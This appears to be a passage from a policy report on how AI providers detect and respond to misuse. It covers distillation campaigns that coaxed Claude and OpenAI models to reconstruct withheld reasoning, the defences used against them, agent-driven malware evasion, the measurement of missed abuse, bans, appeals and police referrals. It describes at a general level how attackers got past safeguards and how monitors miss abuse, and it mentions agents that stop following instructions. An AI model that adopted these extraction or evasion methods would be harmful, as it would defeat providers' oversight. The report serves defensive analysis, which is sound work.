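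Other labs looked for weaknesses in Claude's defences. The most valuable thing to copy is often the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Anthropic withholds the raw trace and returns a coded reference to it, which lets Claude continue from its earlier reasoning later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, started new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Another lab sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Claude's defences rejected the vast majority, but the lab built a larger attack from the few that worked.

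Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, but Fable's cyber safeguards made the attack less effective, and Zhipu eventually gave up. Its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Fable's safeguards worked, but part of their benefit was lost because Zhipu could still turn to less protected models.

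Some labs found ways to collect data without running fake accounts. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors, which had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company that had no obvious link to MiniMax. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic believes its purpose was to harvest users' exchanges. The people sending these requests may be ordinary programmers with ordinary questions. A classifier that looks for suspicious prompts would find little in their traffic, because the abuse happens after the provider has returned the answer.

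OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes the same problem in an operation that began in early July 2026 and tried to get the protected reasoning of the company's models. The operators manipulated conversations so that the model would reproduce the reasoning itself. They didn't break any encryption or get into a database.

### The October 2026 defences

Distillers can replace banned accounts, so both companies have tried to make what each account can obtain less useful. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, and a summary is less useful for training than the full reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also introduced "preserved thinking", which stops new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that came before a piece of reasoning. Attackers had often edited them to get Claude to reveal its reasoning. Anthropic can also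 require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of operating from unsupported countries.

OpenAI made similar changes. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes how the company's API drops protected reasoning if someone edits an earlier message. Classifiers also check the text the model sends to outside tools, in case the model has copied its reasoning there.

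On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that its new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. This reduction is measured in reasoning tokens extracted, which fell by a factor of 10 to 100, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The range is wide, so if distillers used to take 100 billion reasoning tokens a month, they might now take 10 billion or only 1 billion.

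This is a better measure than the number of banned accounts, because it counts what the distillers came for. But a fall in reasoning tokens doesn't mean an equal fall in finished answers or computer code, which can also train a model. Anthropic also has to recognise a distiller before it can count what that distiller took. Suppose distillers took 100 billion tokens before the change and Anthropic could see 80 billion of them. Afterwards it sees only 8 billion, a drop of 90%. If the remaining distillers have become better at hiding and it now sees only a fifth of their traffic, they are really taking 40 billion, so the true reduction is 60%. (These figures are invented.)

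OpenAI's main figure comes from an internal benchmark, so it doesn't depend on finding real distillers. Attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a large improvement, but a benchmark can include only the kinds of attack that its designers thought of or their tools discovered. Even a 0.2% success rate may be enough for a patient attacker. A search of 12,000 attempts, like the one against Claude, would succeed about 24 times, and the attacker could then repeat whatever had worked.

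The value of withholding exact reasoning is also in dispute. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security work. Those that learned from exact traces did better than those that learned from summaries, even after some further training by trial and error. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that look effective right after distillation fail once the copier trains its model further. The amount and kind of further training may explain the difference. If copiers can recover most of the lost performance through their own training, a 90% cut in reasoning tokens will slow them by much less than 90%.

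OpenAI has also kept banning accounts, and its *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes campaign detection and enforcement as one layer of the company's defence. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI closes thousands of linked accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, and that the rate rose sharply in the summer. The company says it wants distillers to get less data, more slowly and at a higher cost. That goal is realistic, because a network that needs tens of thousands of bans a week is still finding new accounts.

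### What agents change

Agents can make the mutate phase much shorter. The Russian-linked espionage group GTG-20006 had automated nearly all of this phase. Its agents rebuilt the group's malware whenever a security product detected it, and once the new version was undetected, they placed it on disposable servers for the next operation. People stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. Anthropic warns that such attackers could, at least in theory, get around detections faster than defenders can develop them.

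In the invented example of the 14-day cycle, the attack worked half the time. If agents cut the workaround time from five days to half a day, the attack would work about 74% of the time, even if Facebook detected it as quickly as before.

An AI provider has one advantage over the makers of security software. An attacker can install an antivirus program and test malware against it in private, but can test a provider's monitor only by sending the provider requests. The lab that tried 12,000 extraction techniques left a record of its search, which the provider can also use to see which techniques succeeded. A provider that recognises such a search early can fix the weakness before the larger attack begins. To recognise it, the provider must first link the test requests, and an attacker can make that harder by spreading them over many accounts.

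Agents also change which features are expensive to alter. Near-identical prompts helped expose the February campaigns, but a language model can cheaply rewrite a prompt thousands of ways. The distiller's purpose is harder to disguise, because the distiller still needs a large number of good answers about the skills it wants to copy, and someone has to pay for them.

Defenders can use the same technology. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse data from the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, although mapping the operation still took ten days. According to 新智元, OpenAI used six AI models as attackers in internal tests, which lets the company look for workarounds before real attackers find them. In the invented cycle, cutting the undetected phase from six days to one would bring the share of time the attack works back down from 74% to 44%. Faster investigation could therefore cancel out faster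 attacks, but only if the provider can act on what it finds. Unlike attackers, its staff may still need time to check that a new classifier doesn't block honest customers.

Frequent model releases make that check harder. Stein and colleagues found that changes to Facebook's interface could break a classifier by changing what a feature meant, so they had to monitor and retrain their classifiers. A new AI model can have the same effect, because customers give it longer jobs, connect it to more tools or move over from the old one. MiniMax's sudden switch to a new model would have been a weak clue by itself, since many honest developers try a new model on its first day. Anthropic went from Fable 5 in June 2026 to Fable 5.2 by November, so a detector trained on a few months of traffic could be learning what was normal for a model many customers had already left.

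A release also lets the defender build in protections that would be difficult to add later, as happened with preserved thinking. But older models with weaker protections are still useful to attackers, as Zhipu showed by returning to Opus 4.6. Anthropic now restricts customers from moving sessions or reasoning from its more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards.

### Are hidden or degraded responses fair?

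Facebook could hide its response because the phisher's messages went to somebody else. A distiller receives the model's output directly, so an AI provider can't pretend to have delivered something it withheld. The nearest equivalent is to give suspected distillers answers that look normal but are less useful for training.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes one way to do this. The method changes how a model chooses the words of its reasoning, so that a student model trained on the text learns less while the original model gets about as many answers right. In a talk of the same name, the speaker reported that the students' accuracy fell from 62% to about 45% when the original model's accuracy was 80%. Most of the altered reasoning looked sensible, but some contained odd fragments, such as computer code in a maths problem about school pupils' money. The speaker acknowledged that a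 distiller could probably filter out such text.

The case for secrecy is that an open refusal helps an attacker find out what works. The lab learned from its 12,000 test requests because it could tell which ones had succeeded. If failures had looked like successes, the lab might have had to train a model on the results to tell them apart, which is far slower and more expensive.

When a provider secretly gives worse answers to customers it suspects of misuse, it harms the honest ones it suspects wrongly. A customer who gets a refusal knows something is wrong and can complain, but one who gets worse answers may blame their own work and keep paying full price. On Facebook, an innocent person who got a hidden response had some messages go undelivered, which was annoying but limited. With agents the damage can spread, because an agent may act on a bad answer before anyone reads it.

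Resellers and stolen API keys make this kind of mistake more likely. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers, and thieves use keys that belong to legitimate companies. If Anthropic secretly degraded its answers to those accounts, it would also harm people who had done nothing wrong, including some who didn't know they were using Claude.

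Open restrictions avoid the deception but affect far more people. Preserved thinking can break software that shortens a long conversation, inserts reminders or changes the available tools partway through. Anthropic tells developers that they may need to adjust such software and explains how to check, so honest developers have to spend some time on the change but can plan for it.

Withholding the reasoning has a more serious drawback. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them when an agent does complicated work unattended. The reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, though it isn't always a reliable account of what the model is doing. If customers see only a summary, they may notice a misbehaving agent later, perhaps after it has deleted something. The provider can still examine the full text where it has permission,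 but it knows much less than the customer about what the agent was supposed to do.

A provider that is confident it has found a distiller can block the request and close the account, as Anthropic says it does. Secretly degraded answers would mostly be useful when the provider is less sure, which is also when it is most likely to harm an honest customer. Openly limiting what the account can obtain would be fairer in those cases, even if it tells some attackers that the provider has noticed them.

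## Measuring the abuse that goes undetected

Anthropic can measure only the distillation it recognises, and counts of banned accounts have the same limitation. The number of bans depends on how much abuse there is and how much of it the provider catches. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts one month and 2,000 the next. If it catches a fifth of abusive accounts in both months, abuse has doubled, and the number of accounts it misses has risen from 4,000 to 8,000. But if there were 5,000 abusive accounts in both months, the provider has become better at catching them, and the number it misses has fallen from 4,000 to 3,000.

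Reports to the authorities also cover only what a company found. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. An outsider can't tell from that number whether OpenAI found most of the cases on its service or a small share of them.

### How platforms estimate what they missed

The usual way to find missed abuse is to pick accounts at random, whether or not any system has flagged them, and have trained people judge each one. Xu and colleagues report that Facebook did this with 20,000 accounts a day. During a month when Deep Entity Classification was running, an average of 3.8% of active accounts were abusive. A daily sample would then contain about 760 abusive accounts, enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.3 percentage points.

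That 3.8% is what remained after all of Facebook's detectors had run. To estimate the new system's contribution, the researchers added back the accounts it had removed, which gave 5.2%. But no part of Facebook ran without the system, so the 5.2% is an inference. It may be too high, because other defences might have caught some of those accounts later, or too low, because attackers might have created more accounts if each one had lasted longer.

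A holdout group would give a more direct answer. The platform leaves a random group of accounts out of the new system and compares abuse in that group with abuse elsewhere. Facebook's engineers were already withholding some responses to abuse in this way in 2011. People in contact with the held-out accounts get less protection. A provider might accept that for spam, but it could hardly let an agent continue breaking into a hospital's network in order to measure abuse.

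User reports can reveal abuse that no classifier recognises, but they are a poor measure of how much abuse there is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found that prevalence on Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. One reason is that people don't always report forbidden content they went looking for. Appeals come from people who think the platform punished them wrongly, so they help identify mistaken enforcement but not attackers the platform missed, who have nothing to appeal.

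### Why random samples fail for rare harms

Random sampling worked for Facebook because abusive accounts were fairly common. If 1 agent session in 100,000 is malicious, a sample of 20,000 sessions contains an average of 0.2 malicious ones, and about 82% of such samples contain none.

Finding no abuse in a sample is weak evidence that the rate is low. By a standard approximation, if reviewers find no cases among n sessions, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3/n. For 20,000 sessions, that is 15 in 100,000, or 15 times the true rate in this example. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, reviewers would need to read 10 million sessions to find around 100 malicious ones. At five minutes per session, that would take more than 800,000 hours.

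Mistakes by the reviewers cause a further problem. Let b be the true base rate, R the share of malicious sessions that reviewers recognise, and F the share of innocent sessions that they wrongly call malicious. Then:

measured prevalence = bR + (1 − b)F

Dobi and colleagues point out that if the true rate of abuse is 0.1% and the reviewers' false positive rate, F, is also 0.1%, about half of the cases reviewers find are false. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the same reviewers would find roughly 100 false cases for every real one.

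If the provider knows R and F, it can correct for these errors:

b = (measured prevalence − F) / (R − F)

For rare harms, though, the estimate depends almost entirely on F. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000, R is 90% and F is 0.1%, so the measured prevalence is about 0.101%. A provider that believed F was 0.09% would estimate a rate of 12 in 100,000, twelve times too high. If it believed F was 0.11%, it would estimate a negative rate. Experts can re-check every session that the first reviewer calls malicious, which removes many false positives but doesn't recover the malicious sessions that the first reviewer missed.

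### Sampling by risk

Reviewers find more abuse if they look where it is likely to be. Pinterest draws a new sample every day to measure the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. An item is more likely to be sampled if it has more views or a higher risk score from a safety model, but even the lowest-scoring items have some chance. A language model then labels the sample, following instructions that policy experts have reviewed.

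This sample overrepresents risky items, so the system weights each item to compensate. An item with a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts as 10 items, and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance counts as 1,000. With the same number of labels, Pinterest found 6 to 11 times as many violations as when it sampled by views alone.

AI providers have difficulty measuring abuse that their monitors score as low-risk. Suppose a provider has 10 million sessions a month, of which 100 are malicious. Its monitor gives 10,000 sessions a high score, and 80 of those are malicious. Reviewers read all 10,000, plus another 10,000 chosen at random from the rest. About 98% of the time, they will find none of the other 20 malicious sessions and estimate a total of 80. Occasionally they will find one, count it as 999 because they read only one in 999 of the remaining sessions, and estimate about 1,080. The estimates are right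 on average, but in most months the provider would conclude that its monitor had missed nothing.

Relying more heavily on the score can make this worse. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the fourth power of the risk score made the margin of error 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself.

### Planted attacks and searches of old logs

A provider with too few real cases to measure its detection can use simulated attacks. Testers run them from ordinary-looking accounts, without warning the staff who review flags, and the provider counts how many it catches. If it catches 80 out of 100, its recall on those attacks is about 80%, give or take 8 percentage points, however rare real attacks are.

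The provider can then estimate how many real attackers it missed. If it also caught 80 real attackers that month, a recall of 80% implies that there were 100 and it missed 20. But real attackers may be harder to catch than testers, as they were for Reflection AI's probe. If recall on real attackers were 40%, there would have been 200 of them, and the provider would have missed 120.

Another method uses attacks that people outside the company discover and report. The provider searches its logs for the accounts involved and checks whether its monitors had already flagged those accounts. If the monitors had flagged 8 of 20 such attacks before they were reported, recall on that group was 40%. The provider can also see when each attack began and what its monitors missed. The sample is biased because outsiders are more likely to discover attacks that cause obvious damage, but it consists of real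 attacks, including some the provider missed.

### What providers may keep and read

Sampling and log searches require records that an AI provider may not have. The table summarises some current arrangements, drawing on Anthropic's *Covered Models* and *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, OpenAI's API documentation, Google's *Additional usage policies*, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which covers Amazon's service for running other companies' models.

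| Arrangement | Content the company keeps | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos models | All, for at least 30 days | A few approved reviewers, for example after a flag |
| Google, Gemini API | All, for 55 days | Authorised staff, after a flag |
| OpenAI, API default | Abuse logs that may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Depends on the case |
| OpenAI, zero retention | None, except images flagged as possible child abuse | OpenAI staff, for those images only |
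| OpenAI, Private Retention | Flagged content and a sample of requests, encrypted | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag | OpenAI staff |
| AWS, Fable 5 and 5.1 | All, for up to 30 days | AWS staff, after a flag |

OpenAI can impose the last two of its arrangements on customers who would otherwise have zero retention, but it must first notify them in writing. It reserves Safety Retention for investigating or preventing severe risks.

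Rules that let staff read only flagged content protect privacy, but they stop staff from finding out what the monitors missed. A language model could read a random sample instead, as Pinterest's does. OpenAI's Private Retention is similar, because automated systems can review the sample of requests it keeps. If that sample is random, OpenAI could use it to estimate how common misuse is without any employee reading a prompt. But OpenAI would have to check the model's accuracy on other data, and that accuracy might not hold for these customers' requests.

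Limits on how long data is kept cause a similar imbalance. In its commercial products, Anthropic keeps content for up to two years if its classifiers flag it as a violation, and keeps the classifiers' scores for up to seven years. It normally deletes unflagged API content from its strongest models after 30 days. If a victim discovers a break-in two months after it happened, the provider may have a record of the attack only if a classifier flagged it at the time. A better classifier released after that can't re-examine the deleted sessions.

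Zero retention leaves even less to search. Anthropic still keeps the safety classifiers' results, so it can count flags, but it can't check the text to see whether they were right. It is offering eligible customers temporary zero retention on its Fable models while it introduces the system that stores data in customers' own clouds. That system will preserve a record, but Anthropic may depend on customers to tell it which flags were correct.

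Cloud partners hold another part of the evidence. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, customers who used it through Amazon had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Amazon now stores and reviews this traffic itself and doesn't share it with the companies that make the models. Customers have to trust one fewer company with their data, but an attacker who uses both Amazon's service and Anthropic's own API leaves part of the record with each company. For most OpenAI models, Amazon keeps only flagged traffic, so a later search couldn't find attacks that weren't flagged.

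### Clio and its successors

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic studies large numbers of conversations without having people read them. One model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. The system converts the descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters. Another model gives each cluster a title and a summary. Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes any summary that still includes private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

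When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the size limits and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a cluster back to its accounts. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Anthropic also used Clio to find accounts reselling access to Claude.

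Anthropic has also used Clio to look for its classifiers' mistakes. A Claude model rated a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, one was probably wrong. The classifiers had flagged résumé advice and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. In a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, they had flagged only 60% of the conversations.

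This comparison can reveal a category of abuse that nobody had thought to look for. But it relies on one model's ratings being correct, so it won't reveal abuse that both the model and the classifiers overlook. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Clio also excludes trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

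Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders design studies with it. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran separate analyses of about 250,000 conversations each for researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. If 1 in 100,000 conversations were malicious, each study would have contained two or three. The pilot included no data from API or business customers, according to Anthropic's appendix, so it left out much of the agent traffic discussed here. Anthropic also found that badly worded questions could lead to misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the original conversations.

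The privacy of such summaries is in dispute. Outside auditors of the pilot could not identify any users, but Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, recovered private details from summaries produced by a local copy of Clio. *Urania* (2025) describes a similar tool with a formal guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can change the published result. This limit protects individual users, but it also prevents the summary from revealing an isolated attack.

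### Figures that would let outsiders judge a provider

A provider could publish its estimated prevalence for each kind of harm, with a margin of error and a clear unit such as sessions or accounts. Facebook's 3.8% shows that a large company can do this. Pinterest measures prevalence daily but keeps the absolute levels for sensitive policies confidential. OpenAI has published a relative figure for misbehaviour. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often customers' agents misbehave, and a model would also receive fewer flags if its misbehaviour were harder to notice.

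Time to detection matters because an agent can do a lot of damage in a day. Anthropic's case reports give some durations, such as about three weeks for the extortionists who used a stolen key. An average over such cases would understate how long attackers go undetected, because it leaves out those whom nobody has caught. If a provider catches half of all attackers after two days and never catches the rest, its average time to detection is two days. The share of planted attacks that it catches within an hour, a day and a week would be more informative, because missed attacks lower that share.

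Providers and researchers have published several recall figures, including those for auto mode and Reflection AI's probe, but the developers usually chose the test cases, which can greatly change the result. At 95% precision, Deep Entity Classification caught only half of the abusive accounts that Facebook's earlier checks had missed, but 98.1% of the abusive accounts in a random sample of all accounts, including those that other systems had already detected. The first figure is much more useful for judging what the system adds.

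Published prevalence figures could also make a careful provider look worse than a careless one, because a provider that searches harder finds more abuse. Independent testers could avoid this by running the same simulated attacks against several providers, with each provider's permission but without its monitoring team's knowledge. They could publish the recall and detection times but keep the attack methods private, so criminals don't learn which ones worked.

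## Blocking, verification, bans and appeals

Even a provider that knew exactly how often its monitors were right would have to decide how to respond to each flag. If a ban were its only option, it would have to be almost certain before acting. Platforms instead use graded responses and reserve bans for cases with the strongest evidence.

### Why a challenge makes a weaker detector usable

Facebook sent suspected fake accounts through a series of challenges, such as solving a CAPTCHA or confirming a phone number, instead of banning them outright. *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems*, by Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues, explains that with billions of users, even a detector with 99% precision would wrongly flag hundreds of thousands of people every day. A real person can pass a challenge and get the account back, often without help from staff.

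Suppose a detector flags 1,000 accounts, of which 700 are fake. Banning them all would shut out 300 real people. If the service instead sends all 1,000 a challenge that 90% of real people and 20% of fake accounts pass (invented figures), it shuts out 30 real people and 560 fake accounts, but lets 140 fake accounts back in. About 95% of the accounts it removes are fake, although only 70% of the flags were right.

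A challenge can't make up for a detector whose flags are nearly all wrong. In the earlier example of 10 million agent sessions, the monitor flagged 66 malicious sessions and about 150,000 innocent ones. The same challenge would stop about 53 of the malicious sessions and about 15,000 of the innocent ones.

### Facebook's verification study

Facebook kept changing its challenges and needed to know whether each change helped. The study, published in 2020, describes how Facebook split suspected accounts at random between the old and new versions of a challenge, then compared how many real and fake accounts passed each. It counted the two kinds separately because an increase in the total could come from either.

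The hard part was telling which accounts were real, because Facebook's detectors had already flagged every account in the experiment as likely fake. Expert reviewers could sort them into abusive accounts, genuine ones, and "empty" ones that had done too little to judge. But they had to label about 400 accounts per group to estimate the share of each type to within five percentage points. Checking several experiments a week, more than once each, would have required tens of thousands of labels. Facebook's existing bot-detection model was right about 86% of the accounts it classified as abusive, but it detected only 6% of the abusive accounts that had passed.

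Kozlov and colleagues instead waited for a set period after an account passed, then used a classifier to assess its behavior during that period. The signals included the number of friends, the time spent on the News Feed and reports from other users. The final version was retrained automatically every day on recent human labels. The table compares its decisions with those of the expert reviewers.

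| Type of account | Precision, November 2018 | Recall, November 2018 | Precision, May 2019 | Recall, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 73% | 61% | 68% | 62% |
| Genuine | 71% | 71% | 61% | 61% |
| Empty | 78% | 86% | 74% | 81% |

Facebook used this classifier only to compare versions of a challenge, and it would have been too inaccurate to be a good basis for bans. Between July 2018 and May 2019, the company ran more than 120 experiments with 20,000 human labels, and it estimated that the classifier had made another 50,000 labels unnecessary. Reviewers then labelled accounts mainly to confirm promising results. Another version of the classifier produced results 81% sooner but correctly identified only 36% of genuine users, partly because many hadn't yet done much on the site.

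Passing the challenges was weak evidence that an account was genuine. The study's baseline figures imply that in September 2018 about a third of the accounts that passed were abusive and only a quarter were clearly genuine.

After launching a change, Facebook kept a small holdout group without it, which revealed three cases in which attackers had learned to beat a new feature. The classifier also needed monitoring. An early version's "genuine" labels were correct 76% of the time in March 2018 and 25% of the time three months later, because one of its signals no longer separated real accounts from fake ones.

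Early versions of the classifier also treated a mobile number as a sign that an account was genuine. Since the text-message challenge required a number, any experiment that sent more people to it changed how the classifier labeled accounts, whether or not it kept out more fakes. An AI provider could make the same mistake with ID checks, which will always seem to work if it treats verified accounts as trustworthy by definition.

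### Questions an agent can't answer

A CAPTCHA can't separate honest API customers from criminals, because both use programs. Either group can also have a person solve the puzzle. Neural networks have also broken CAPTCHAs, according to research cited by Kozlov and colleagues.

A provider that suspects an agent of attacking a network needs to know whether the network's owner agreed to the work. The agent can't settle this, because its only information about it comes from its user. The provider has to ask a person, who may be asleep while the agent works. A day's delay to an agent that processes a hospital's lab results could harm patients, whereas on Facebook it usually meant a day without friends' photos.

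Stopping an agent halfway can do more damage than either letting it finish or never letting it start. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database. If the provider suspends the account after the agent has shut down the old system but before it has started the new one, the company has no working system. If the job itself looks harmless, the provider could refuse new work, warn the customer and let the agent reach a safe stopping point. But it should immediately stop an agent that is encrypting a stranger's files.

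A provider may also have to block more users than necessary because it lacks the information to be more selective. On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Businesses that had moved their work to it lost access for more than two weeks, although they had broken no rule.

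### Refusals and weaker models

The mildest response is to block one request and leave the rest of the job alone. Guru and colleagues describe how Anthropic now does this on its most capable models for prohibited activity such as ransomware development or mass data theft. A customer blocked by mistake loses only one step, but an attacker loses little more and can try again with different wording or divide the request into parts.

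Rerouting a request to a less capable model is a gentler kind of block. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, requests that its classifiers linked to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation went to Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic told users whenever this happened. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from deeplearning.ai, Anthropic also rerouted requests about building cutting-edge AI and let customers choose a refusal instead.

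That choice matters more for agents than for chat. A person who sees the notice can read the answer more carefully, but an unattended program may continue as if nothing had changed. A company might prefer a refusal for delicate work, because an error message stops the job and a subtly worse answer may not.

Rerouting a request to a weaker model protects against misuse only to the extent that the stronger model is more dangerous. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit demonstration. Sending such a request to Opus 4.8 would therefore have prevented very little. Rerouting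 is more useful for work that only the strongest models do well, such as planning and running a long attack.

If a provider doubts the customer more than the request, it can ask for proof of identity, send the customer to a verified-access programme, or temporarily suspend the account. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence. After several such chats, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). A pause gives staff time to review the case, and a mistaken pause harms the user less than a mistaken ban.

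### Bans and appeals

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that when the company bans someone, it may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. Users can appeal to have the action reversed. But OpenAI doesn't give totals for bans, appeals or reversals on its transparency page, which covers government data requests and child-safety reports.

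Anthropic does publish totals. The table combines Anthropic's July 2026 figures with those it released in February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 |
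| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. The crackdown on distillers' fake accounts may explain part of the increase in bans, but Anthropic gives no breakdown. The totals also include both bans for misuse and bans for opening accounts in unsupported countries.

The 42,000 reversals amount to about 0.4% of the bans in the first half of 2026, but they leave out wrongly banned people who never appealed and any whose appeals were wrongly rejected. If only a quarter of wrongly banned users had appealed successfully, the total wrongly banned would have been 168,000, or about 1.5% of all bans. The overall rate is also a poor measure of the risk to an established business, because millions of throwaway accounts could hide a much higher error rate among long-standing customers.

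No AI Lockout, a users' campaign, wants every appeal to get a real review, a real reason and a path to reinstatement. It points out that only about 3.3% of appeals to Anthropic succeeded in late 2025. A low success rate could mean that the bans were accurate or that the reviews were careless. The jump in the success rate to 11% is just as ambiguous, since either more mistaken bans or fairer reviews would produce it. Anthropic could test whether its rejections were right by having a second team judge a random sample of rejected appeals without seeing the first decision. It could also use Facebook's method of checking how often reinstated accounts go on to break the rules.

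Appeals need to be fast as well as accurate. People on Anthropic's consumer plans can still log in to export their data after a ban, so they don't lose it. But a company whose agents have stopped mainly needs them running again, and a correct decision that takes three weeks may come too late. An appeals process designed for individual chat users could therefore be too slow for businesses.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting and referrals to the police

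Closing an account stops the spam sent through it, but not violence that its user is planning elsewhere. OpenAI banned an 18-year-old's ChatGPT account eight months before she killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026.

Two weeks after the attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers had considered whether to refer it to the police. They saw no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral, so OpenAI banned the account without telling anyone. ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that the conversations described violent scenarios and that employees had debated whether to report them.

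The ban also failed to keep the attacker off ChatGPT. She had a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return had missed. OpenAI found it only after the police released her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

The old rule required too much detail, since people who plan violence may never tell a chatbot whom they will attack, how or when. Under the revised rule, OpenAI can refer a case without those details if it sees signs of an imminent and credible risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company found it today. OpenAI also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

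OpenAI had started revising the rule some months before the letter, so the change was at least partly under way before people knew of the attacker. But a looser rule helps with old cases only if someone reviews them again, so a provider that changes its threshold could recheck its most serious past bans if it still has the records.

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police (Futurism, *Too Little, Too Late*). British Columbia and the local school board sued the company and Altman in September. No court has yet held that an AI company has a duty to warn the police, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). The province also complains that OpenAI won't give it the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

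OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many arrests followed. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing these numbers.

One of the cases shows how a referral can affect the person reported. A Brazilian farmer allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody. He now wears an electronic bracelet and may not approach his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The police may have saved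 a child's life, but if they acted wrongly, an appeal to OpenAI could not undo the time he spent in custody.

Such mistakes are hard to avoid when threats are rare. If a referral rule wrongly caught one user in a million each year, a service with 500 million users would report 500 innocent people to the police. OpenAI therefore has human reviewers read conversations flagged by its classifier in context, then investigate the most serious cases in more depth, before it refers anyone to the police.

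Agent logs can be clearer evidence than conversations because they record what was done, not just what someone wanted. If a log shows an agent copying a company's files, warning the company may prevent more harm than calling the police, who could take days to find the right person in the right country.

### Sharing warnings between providers

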